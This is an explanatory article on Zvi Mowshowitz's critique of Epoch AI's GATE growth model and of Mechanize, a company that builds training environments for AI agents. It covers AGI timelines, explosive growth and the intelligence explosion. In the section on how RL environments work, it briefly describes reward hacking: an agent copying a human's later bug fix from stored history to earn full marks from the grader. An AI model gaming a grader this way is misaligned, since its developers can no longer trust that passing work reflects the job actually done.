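# Zvi Mowshowitz on Epoch AI's forecasts and the founding of Mechanize

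## The people, Epoch AI and the company Mechanize

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that makes simulated workplaces in which AI systems learn to do jobs. Three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and forecasts AI progress, announced the company in April 2025 and said they wanted to automate the entire economy. Their announcement started a debate about how soon AI could do all human work, how that would affect economic growth, and whether anyone should speed it up. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the founders at length. He agrees with them that growth could become very fast but disagrees on most other points.

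Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter mostly about AI, and he expects advanced AI to be very dangerous, possibly fatal to everyone. His March 2025 post "On (Not) Feeling the AGI" discusses GATE, Epoch AI's model of how computing power and automation contribute to economic growth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do.) "You Better Mechanize", published a month later, reviews the launch of Mechanize and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with two of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Mowshowitz admits that much of this second post is "a collection of mini-rants". He grants that founding Mechanize made sense given what the founders believe, chiefly that AGI is fairly far off and that speeding up AI does not make its problems harder to solve, but he thinks both of these beliefs are wrong.

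Patel is an investor in Mechanize and had a financial stake in his guests' plan when he interviewed them. He does press them, asking for instance whether current systems aren't already almost there.

### Epoch AI and the three founders

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022. The organisation collects data on AI, forecasts its economic effects and runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that measure AI capabilities. One recent benchmark, MirrorCode, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its researchers believe the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Gotree's code is public, so the model may have seen it in training, but the researchers screened for memorisation, and AI also rebuilt several programs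 that passed the screen.

Epoch AI also publishes a newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, in which staff and guests argue for their own opinions, with a notice that Epoch AI as a whole may not share them. The distinction matters in this dispute because GATE is Epoch AI's institutional work, while Besiroglu and Erdil gave Patel their own views as founders of a business whose plan depends on those views.

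Besiroglu became Mechanize's chief executive. Erdil had been a researcher at Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. The third founder, Matthew Barnett, had been a staff researcher there, and the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle also lists him as a former data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus and a former script writer for the video channel Rational Animations. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had already left Epoch AI when the news of Mechanize came out, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for another month or so. Some of the anger at the launch was directed at Epoch AI.

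### The launch announcement

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced on 17 April that Mechanize would produce "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" that would make possible "the full automation of the economy". The simulations were to cover everything people do at work, including using a computer, finishing long tasks with no clear test of success, coordinating with others, and changing priorities when something gets in the way. The founders wrote that current models could not do this work because they were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and could not carry out a long plan without going off course.

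The founders measured the market by wages, which total around $18 trillion a year in the United States and, by their estimate, around $60 trillion worldwide. These figures are the current cost of the labour they hope to automate, not a forecast of revenue, since a company competing to sell automated labour would have to charge much less than the wages it replaced.

In the announcement's most contested sentence, Barnett and colleagues expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labour "rather than from 'geniuses in a data center'". The phrase echoes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would compress decades of science into a few years. Someone who shares Amodei's view will want to know when AI can do research, above all AI research, but on the founders' view that matters much less than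 when AI can do ordinary work such as accounting. This expectation fits their other views. For example, they also expect that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, will not arrive before about 2045.

"The full automation of the economy" includes plumbing and surgery, but Besiroglu told the news site TechCrunch that the company's immediate focus was white-collar work, which needs no robots.

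Mechanize's website lists its investors as Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; Patel; Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic; and Marcus Abramovitch. The copy of the announcement that Mowshowitz quoted also lists Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist. It is unclear why the two lists differ. If Dean did invest, he had a stake in Mechanize more than a year before Google negotiated with the company.

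### How a reinforcement learning environment works

Mechanize makes reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic graders, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. One task might be to repair a calendar program that shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for *Gradient Updates*, describe how these environments generally work.

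1. The agent, an AI model that can take actions on a computer, receives written instructions: find the fault and fix it. It also receives the program's code, frozen at a point before any human had fixed the bug, on a virtual machine where it can do no damage.
2. The agent works. It searches the files, runs the program, edits some lines, runs it again, and stops when it takes the job to be finished.
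3. A grader runs a set of tests on the result. Some of the tests failed before and should now pass. Others passed before and must go on passing, so that the agent cannot mend the calendar by breaking the reminders.
4. The grader turns the outcome into a number, the reward. In the simplest case this is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the kinds of steps that earned a reward become more likely next time.

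In the last step, the lab has the model try the same task many times, say 64, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is about 0.03. Each success is 0.97 above that and pushes the model strongly towards what it did in that attempt, while each of the 62 failures pushes it very slightly away. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the task must be neither too hard nor too easy. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

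A model in training gets better at whatever the grader rewards, which may not be the job its makers intended. In the calendar example, the project's stored history might include the later version in which a human fixed the bug, and an agent that found and copied it would get full marks. People in the field call this reward hacking, and the interviewees named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality.

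### What Mechanize sells

The company began with software engineering. It sells its environments to leading AI labs, which use them to train or evaluate models. Code suits this method because a machine can check much of it. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* adds that programming may be among both the first and the last kinds of office work that AI takes over, because architecture decisions, team coordination and years of maintenance are much harder to automate than writing a function.

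In a guide for job applicants, Mechanize compares a task to the take-home test an employer gives a candidate. One engineer owns each task from the idea to the final check, which typically takes about a week. The engineers direct coding agents and write little code themselves, because "humans writing code is too slow". New hires' most common mistake is underestimating the agents, and Mechanize advises them to make the task they first had in mind ten times harder.

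Mechanize's engineers spend most of the week on the grader. Ordinary software tests are dependable but require the engineer to spell out every detail in the instructions. A second AI model that grades against a list of criteria is more flexible but less consistent. Mechanize combines the two, then has engineers read many failed attempts to find out whether the agent or the task was at fault. In one bad case, the instructions told the agent to push its work to the main branch, the main copy of the code. The agent made its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch of that copy. The grader checked the original, found nothing and gave a zero, mostly because of how the task was worded. Mechanize wants failures more like those of a careless colleague, such as settling an ambiguous design question alone instead of asking.

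This is slow work for a product that other firms sell cheaply. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible for complex software. Mechanize responds that a lab spends, by its estimate, about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a shoddy task wastes more money than it saves. Mechanize has an interest in this estimate because it sells expensive tasks, but the reasoning holds wherever computing costs more than the task. Barber and Denain also expect labs to spend far more on computing than on environments.

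Labs keep their purchases confidential, so the best public sample of the work is a benchmark. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) ask models to write from scratch an emulator, a program that lets a modern computer run games made for the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's 2001 handheld console. The model has 24 hours, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report on the company.

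The grading works because the console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same buttons pressed at the same moments always produce the same game. Yang and colleagues recorded button presses that carry a player through, for example, the first few levels. They replayed these in both the agent's emulator and Mesen2, an existing emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compared the two pictures frame by frame. An emulator that looks right for only a few seconds will drift from the reference and lose marks. Further tests check the sound and the finer behaviour of the hardware, but the replayed games count for most of the score, according to the page where Epoch AI now tracks results on its former colleagues' benchmark. The designers warn that one task cannot rank models at software engineering in general.

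### Money and the Google deal

In April 2026, a year after its launch, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Devendra Chaplot, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought a little under 2 percent of the company. Because it is based on a few people buying such a small share, the valuation is weak evidence of what the whole company is worth.

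Stronger evidence came on 5 August, when Business Insider reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. Dina (2026) explains in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google would not buy the company but would hire some of its staff to evaluate and develop Google's models, and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Mechanize would continue to exist, own what it had built, and could still sell to Google's rivals. Both companies declined to comment, and the terms could still change.

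Google had a fairly clear motive for the deal, because its coding agents had a poorer reputation than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). It had already made a similar arrangement with Windsurf, another coding startup, hiring the team. Windsurf's former chief executive, Varun Mohan, went on to lead Google's programming tool Antigravity. Hiring a startup's people and licensing its technology gives a big company much of what a takeover would, without the antitrust review that a merger invites.

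On 12 September Business Insider reported that the deal was complete. The fullest account of that story is in Chinese, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed a job at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved too. They work mainly on mid-training, the stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. Successful runs from RL environments are useful at this stage as examples for the model to imitate.

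The price is less certain than the headlines suggest. People close to the negotiation said Google was discussing a price of $1.5 billion in August, but that figure is not confirmed as what Google paid. The Chinese account describes the financial terms as now public, which may be an error for "not public", since the only sum it gives is the $1.5 billion from those earlier talks.

It is also unclear where the other two founders, Erdil and Barnett, went. According to the same account, Mechanize has lost its founding team, which suggests that they left too, but the account names neither and gives a new employer only for Besiroglu. The company has a new chief executive, Guive Assadi, and 新浪网 expects it to carry on with its remaining business. It had about 35 people before the deal and has lost roughly a third of them or more.

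## Would AI automation bring explosive economic growth?

In this debate, explosive growth means world output growing roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3. The world economy would then double in about two years and eight months, rather than a little over 23 years. After twenty years it would be 190 times its starting size, compared with 1.8 times at 3 percent growth.

Well before they started Mechanize, two of its founders argued that AI automation could bring explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reason that an economy can turn its output into new factories but not into new workers, so each extra factory has fewer people to run it and adds less than the one before. If AI can do people's jobs, that limit goes away, because the economy can build more computers.

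They estimated what an AI worker would cost. A human brain does perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and that much computing cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, a standard growth model gives explosive growth, even with no new inventions, if the economy reinvests about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have often done. But if the brain does ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though hardware costs were halving about every two and a half years.

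AI workers could also do research. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling the machines and AI workers, with no new ideas, raised output by about 60 percent or more. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at only about even.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI released its growth model, GATE, in March 2025. All three Mechanize founders contributed to it, and Epoch AI credits Erdil with starting the project. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop that begins with investment in computing.

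The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If C is the world's stock of effective compute, then in each year:

change in C = (software growth × C) − (0.3 × C) + (I × H × S)

Better software improves every chip already in use, so its growth rate multiplies the whole stock. Wear and obsolescence remove about 30 percent of the stock a year. The last term represents new chips, where I is the spending on them, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and S is software efficiency. Chip factories take years to build, so the model makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive.

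Some of this compute goes into training, and the size of the largest training run determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. That share stays fixed until training compute reaches a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share, until AI can do everything. For example, if AI starts with 10 percent of tasks and full automation takes 10,000 times as much training compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates another 22.5 percent of all tasks. Letting a model think for longer can substitute for a larger training run, but only up to a limit.

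The rest of the compute runs AI workers. Their number on any task is the computing power running on it divided by the computing power needed to match one person. They join human workers in producing output, Y:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

Here K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is the general level of technology, and W is the total work done, combined across all tasks. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Its default value of −0.65 makes tasks complements, so a shortage of any one limits the total.

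Part of the output then goes into more chips, research and capital, and the loop repeats. An imaginary planner who knows the future makes all of these decisions to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

Epoch AI's announcement gave the headline result as 30 percent annual growth, with full automation in decades. The launch post, *GATE* (2025), gives a wider range of 6 to 60 percent a year while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent. With the model's default settings, the planner immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch AI itself called unrealistic.

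The model leaves out regulation and the possibility that people lose control of AI or that AI kills them. It holds all technology outside AI fixed, which makes projected growth slower, and assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, which makes it faster. Epoch AI warns users that the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts. The organisation trusts the general pattern more than the numbers.

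### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz's March post, "On (Not) Feeling the AGI", is mostly about people who talk of AGI without expecting it to change much. His main example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had compared AGI to the transistor, as something cheap and found everywhere that gives no one in particular an advantage. Mowshowitz found GATE a relief. He considers very high growth highly plausible, provided people keep control of AI, it serves human ends, and its abilities keep improving.

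Mowshowitz objects that GATE omits frictions such as regulation, law and social resistance, which Epoch AI acknowledges. If AI improves itself very quickly, he expects it to get past most obstacles, so these frictions may not matter much. If it doesn't, they largely determine how fast the economy grows. GATE is therefore least informative about slower futures, where a growth forecast would be most useful.

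Mowshowitz also doubts that the model will persuade many sceptics, because it doesn't address their real objections. In what he describes as a quick sketch of these objections, he says some people think explosive growth sounds like science fiction, or don't want to think about what it would imply. Others argue that AI may stall before superintelligence, robots may continue to perform poorly, physical processes may take too long, or people may run out of things they want. He dismisses most versions of "intelligence only goes so far" as a failure to imagine what a much more capable mind could do, though he asserts this more than he argues for it.

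Dean Ball, a policy analyst, expected AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth for about twenty years, which he called "*wildly* optimistic and bullish". That would make the economy 35 to 64 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Mowshowitz compares this to turning Portugal into the Netherlands, and he doesn't believe that two decades of such a technology would do so little.

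The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ball whether even superintelligence would fail to produce 10 percent growth. Ball answered that he didn't expect AI to beat people at everything, and that beating them at 100 percent of tasks is very different from 99 percent. His examples of what would remain for people included giving massages, tasting food and saying sorry. He then said that his estimate covered only software and that he could imagine 10 percent growth with robots, which removes much of the disagreement. Mowshowitz replied that leaving out robots was like thinking about the steam engine without railways, and that even without them he expected more growth than Ball did.

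### The Baumol effect

A reader of the March post objected that Mowshowitz had missed the best argument against explosive growth, the Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity does not rise take a growing share of spending and slow total growth. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that workers produce twice as efficiently every year, and half on services that never improve. Overall productivity grows by about 50 percent in the first year. But as the goods become cheap, people want only so many of them and spend more of their money on services. Once goods make up 5 percent of spending, the same doubling raises overall productivity by only about 5 percent.

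The reader quoted two growth economists, Dietrich Vollrath and Ben Jones. Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester in 2018. Yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so feats like this barely affect total output.

Another reader replied that a farming society could have used the same reasoning to conclude that 3 percent growth was impossible. The slow sectors can lag behind the rest as long as they improve fast enough. Anyone who thinks they will hold growth down therefore has to say by how much.

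A simple case gives a lower bound on what automation could do. Suppose every task is essential, no task can substitute for another, and AI does a share f of them in unlimited amounts. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1−f) times as many people, and output can rise by at most that factor. Automating 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by at most 1.43, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by at most 10.

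GATE's assumptions are looser, because plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this, in which the ceiling is (1−f) raised to the power (1−ρ)/ρ. The results are:

| Share of tasks automated | No substitution | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.65 (GATE's default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.43 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 5.8 times |
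| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | about 345 times |

The figures assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, and in GATE, buildings and machines would have to grow in step. The last row also shows how much the results depend on ρ, which nobody has measured for AI.

These figures are levels of output, and the growth rate depends on how long the automation takes. With no substitution, an economy growing 20 percent a year would reach the full 1.43-fold gain in two years. With GATE's default, it could grow at that rate for about five years.

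Even with no substitution, Ball's estimate of an economy 35 to 64 percent larger corresponds to AI taking over only about 26 to 39 percent of tasks in twenty years. That is a defensible guess for software without robots, but it is hard to reconcile with AI that does 90 percent of all work, which would allow growth of about 12 percent a year over the same period.

Epoch AI replied more fully to the Baumol objection in June 2025. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that in GATE's default run, growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI had automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent required 50 to 70 percent automation. They then added three pessimistic assumptions at once: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached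 12 percent at 40 percent automation, about the fastest that East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century, and became explosive around full automation.

This answers much of the objection, but not Vollrath's part, which was about the products people buy. GATE's households in effect consume a single good, so their spending can't shift towards products that AI fails to improve. The technical paper lists this as a limitation and says that including multiple goods could make Baumol effects stronger.

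In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Benzell and Fradkin criticized GATE for using a single number, ρ, to describe how well any task can replace any other. In the model, driving a bus can replace trimming a hedge as well as cutting hair can replace washing it. They also mocked the assumption that AI has already automated 10 percent of tasks as baseless. That is a little unfair, since Epoch AI chose the starting share to match current spending on computing, though this only makes it consistent with the rest of the model. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously but warned that its general predictions might be fragile if ρ changes as AI improves.

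### Broad automation or research

GATE holds technology outside AI fixed, so almost all of its growth comes from AI doing more work. Erdil and Barnett think the real economy will be similar. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that people in the industry overestimate how much of AI's value will come from research.

Their main evidence is the growth in US output per hour, which averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute roughly 0.4 points of this, or 20 percent, to private and public research and development. About half of the growth came from workers having more capital to use, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work would create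 the most value.

They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. The other 8 include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and they expect that by the time AI can do those, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They accept that AI that only did research would still add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

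Mowshowitz replies that formal R&D is too narrow a measure of what matters, which is "generally figuring things out". He argues that AI would speed this up everywhere, and that most of it happens outside any research budget. He also notes that broad automation is possible only because of AI research, so part of the value of automation belongs to that research.

Erdil and Barnett's breakdown gives him some support. Better management and learning on the job are both ways of figuring things out, and they fall outside the 20 percent. The half that they credit to capital also includes machines that somebody had to invent first. But his reply doesn't support the view they were attacking, in which AI research comes first and transforms everything else. If figuring things out happens in every office and workshop, AI has to be used in those places to speed it up, which is close to what Erdil and Barnett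 expect. Whether AI could first improve itself without much help from the wider economy is a separate dispute.

### Bottlenecks and 30 percent growth

Besiroglu and Erdil's April conversation with Patel puzzled Mowshowitz. They spent most of the first hour explaining that AI wouldn't be very effective for a long time, because new technology needs data, physical inputs, supply chains and years of learning by doing, and because regulation gets in the way. Yet they then predicted 30 percent growth. Mowshowitz's best guess was that they believe an economy can have many bottlenecks and still grow very fast.

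The two claims are partly reconcilable because they cover different periods. The doubts in the first hour are mostly about when AI will be able to do people's jobs. The growth forecast is about what happens after that, when the economy can add workers as fast as it can build computers. The founders compared this to China's rapid growth, with the addition of a sudden jump in the labour force.

Erdil also distinguished the rate of growth from the level of output, which Mowshowitz calls a great point. World output is around $10,000 per person per year. Someone who says people could never use ten times as much is objecting to a level of output. The world would reach that level even at 3 percent growth, in about 78 years, compared with just under nine years at 30 percent. The founders add that some people already happily spend millions a year, so a lack of wants is unlikely to stop growth anywhere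 near today's level.

Even with this distinction, the bottlenecks that the founders themselves listed remain objections to the growth rate, because supply chains and learning by doing limit how fast an economy can change. Erdil and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 that automation might take so long that growth never became explosive. Their position is consistent, but it supports a large acceleration better than it supports 30 percent growth. East Asia offers a precedent for growth of about 12 percent, and anything higher depends on how quickly AI workers multiply.

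The founders consider regulation the most serious objection, but they doubt that governments could coordinate well enough to stop the technology. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu pointed to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England had given up on the bans by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep technology from spreading abroad. A domestic rule requiring a human doctor or judge is much easier to enforce, and such rules could hold back automation of exactly the tasks that matter most in the Baumol argument.

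### Growth in 2025 and 2026

GATE's default run starts in 2025, and actual events have not matched it. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI that year. OpenAI's Stargate, one of the largest projects announced at the time, was a $500 billion commitment. In the default run, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027.

Global growth has stayed ordinary. The International Monetary Fund puts it at 3.5 percent in 2025 and expects 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to 后's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026), a Chinese report on the fund's October outlook. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

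Epoch AI's staff never believed the 23 percent prediction. Potlogea and Ho called it extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin gave it about one chance in a thousand. Its failure is mainly evidence against the model's assumption of an all-knowing planner. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did 30 percent of the world's work, because nobody made the investments that were supposed to lead to that. Potlogea and Ho suggested that the world might be investing too little, but allowed that investors might see a flaw in the model.

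The recent figures fit Mowshowitz's complaint about frictions better. Both organisations say investment in AI has supported growth, but so far this support has come mostly from spending on chips and data centres. The OECD found that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, which is well below even Ball's forecast.

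## When will AI match human workers, and will it then improve itself?

Growth can't speed up in the way the founders describe until AI can do people's jobs, and in 2025 they thought that was a long way off. Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu when they expected a drop-in remote worker, an AI that can replace a person in any job done through a computer without the job being redesigned. Erdil expected an AI that can do "literally everything" people can do remotely around 2045. Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

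Mowshowitz writes that "the Mechanize folks" don't expect superintelligence until 2045, but that date was Erdil's alone and was for remote workers, not superintelligence. Barnett expected much faster progress. On an Epoch AI podcast from around the same time, the two compared their median estimates of when sustained economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. They noticed that Barnett was roughly as far from Anthropic's Amodei as from Erdil.

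### The founders' case for late dates

Besiroglu based his argument on computing power. The compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade. In that time AI gained perhaps three big abilities, or about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning through maths and code. A remote worker might need several more, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and handling images and sound as well as a person does. But Besiroglu thought compute might grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

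By that count, the remaining growth is enough for about one more big ability. After that, compute would grow mainly because chips get cheaper. If their cost keeps halving every two and a half years, as it was in 2023, it would take about 25 years for a fixed budget to buy a thousand times more compute. The argument is weakest in how it counts abilities. Someone else could divide up the last decade differently, and nobody knows how many abilities are still missing.

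Erdil put the most stress on agency, by which he meant carrying out a plan and changing it when circumstances change. His example was Anthropic's Claude playing the game Pokémon Red. Claude could probably have told a player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours. Barnett had seen something similar when he tried OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It kept going in circles because it couldn't work out how to reach the next page.

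The founders connect these failures to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for AI, while tasks people do without thinking are often hard for it. They think this is because evolution had a very long time to perfect movement and perception, much less time for advanced language, and almost none for chess.

Erdil suggested judging whether evolution has optimised a skill by how much people differ at it. A huge spread in ability suggests that evolution never did, so AI may overtake people quickly. Chess programs, for example, needed about 100,000 times more computing power to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion, while people's food needs differ by far less. People differ much less at assembling IKEA furniture, which suggests that it will be harder for machines. Erdil called this a tendency with counterexamples.

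### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz's main reply to the compute argument is that efficiency gains can replace hardware. Besiroglu himself estimated that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become about 100 times cheaper, although that estimate doesn't cover training a better one. Mowshowitz also points to new training methods and better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and helps it keep track of a task. The founders would answer that software progress has itself depended on growing hardware, so the two could slow down together. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion also depends on whether software can keep improving without more hardware.

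He makes a similar point about Moravec's paradox. People use the same brain for chess and walking, so he argues that our advantage at walking must come from better algorithms, and AI may not need another thousandfold increase in compute to catch up. But somebody still has to find those algorithms, and the only reason he gives to think that will be quick is the recent progress in robots and computer vision.

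Erdil also said that an AI with the abilities of animals might already be AGI. He thinks humans pulled ahead largely because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from. Mowshowitz finds this absurd as an explanation of human success, but says that even if true, it would support early forecasts. He argues that AIs should get a further jump of the same kind because they can copy everything they learn, while people die and can pass on only a little of what they know.

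The founders had also noted how little of the economy AI had automated. Mowshowitz compares this to pointing out in February 2020 that there weren't many Covid cases. He is right that a small number is little guide to where exponential growth will lead, but Erdil hadn't relied on it. Erdil said that extrapolating from it would give a date centuries away, that he didn't believe this either, and that no existing trend line shows when full automation will arrive.

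The last reply concerns jobs. When Patel suggested that AI was almost there, Erdil answered that it couldn't even book a flight properly. He expected it to manage this by the end of 2025, but said it would hardly matter because travel agents spend little of their time booking flights. Mowshowitz asks why AI wouldn't soon do the rest of the job too, since an AI that is good at one part will probably be good at the others. He adds that if AI does 90 percent of the work of ten people, one person can do what is left and the employer can fire the other nine.

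### The travel agent

To test this, Mowshowitz had o3, an OpenAI model, break a travel agent's work into six parts. He then gave his own estimates, because he found o3's too conservative:

1. **Data plumbing**, or connecting the sources of travel information: solved by the end of 2025 "if anyone cares".
2. **Search and optimisation:** basically solved already, and superhuman by the end of 2025.
3. **Finding out what the customer wants** and suggesting ideas: above the human baseline now, with a little work.
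4. **Transactions and compliance:** 2026 at the latest, again if anyone cares.
5. **Live problems**, such as a customer who needs help at 3am: AI already has the advantage, except where it has to negotiate with people. He gives no date.
6. **Negotiation and human factors:** no date, because it depends on whether a hotel concierge will deal with an AI. He expects AI to do well outside the very top of the market.

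Even on its slower schedule, o3 thought AI could plausibly eliminate two-thirds of the remaining travel agents by the mid-2030s.

The travel agent example is a good argument that most of a job can disappear well before all of it does. It is a weaker argument against Erdil's date, which is for an AI that can do everything. If most travel agents lose their jobs but a few keep theirs because they are good at charming concierges, AI has not yet met Erdil's definition. Erdil's claim that automating bookings would barely matter is harder to defend, because Mowshowitz expects the neighbouring tasks to be automated at almost the same time.

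### "Intelligence denialism"

In the interview, Besiroglu said the world isn't "totally bottlenecked by not having enough good reasoning". Mowshowitz calls this "intelligence denialism". He argues that people wouldn't spend so much of their lives and money on education if reasoning mattered so little. He also blames bad reasoning for that spring's economic crisis, which forecasters expected to take several percentage points off GDP.

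The label doesn't fit what Besiroglu said. He called intelligence "kind of important" but argued that growth also needs better supply chains, demand for new products, and complementary inventions in other industries. Mowshowitz agrees that reasoning isn't the only bottleneck.

But Besiroglu also said that much more intelligence wouldn't speed up growth very much, and Mowshowitz has a better objection to this claim. Somebody has to work out how to upgrade the supply chains and invent the complementary technology, and good reasoning helps with all of it. Besiroglu needs to show that this work would remain slow even with far more good reasoners doing it. He gave reasons to expect some delay but didn't estimate how much.

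### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Besiroglu thinks the term is about as useful as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since finance, farming, transport and cities all changed too. Patel pressed him on the narrower case of AI improving its own software on roughly the same chips.

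Besiroglu replied that this depends on the returns to research, which economists have long studied. A standard equation makes the point precisely. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

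If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if β is greater.

Small differences in λ and β greatly change how fast software improves. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a year. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take less than five years. If λ and β are equal, ten doublings take ten years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, ten doublings take about 30 years.

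Besiroglu said that the estimates for AI and for older kinds of software are ambiguous about which case is right, and that the data isn't great. A second problem, he added, is that researchers also need hardware for experiments. If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research and the number of chips is fixed, the λ in the exponent is effectively halved. In the first example, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which is below β, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding.

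He had several reasons for thinking experiments matter this much. AI software improved faster in the same years that compute did. Most of the new ideas came from labs with a lot of chips. Some of the most important, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of using hardware better.

Patel objected that two things rising together doesn't show that one causes the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind with less compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. He cited Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers, who said they would make about a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their compute. If so, AI researchers who think 30 times faster on the same chips would still speed up progress about tenfold.

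Erdil answered that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute. A single researcher who loses chips can still learn from others who have them. This objection to the survey is fair, but it leaves both sides without direct evidence.

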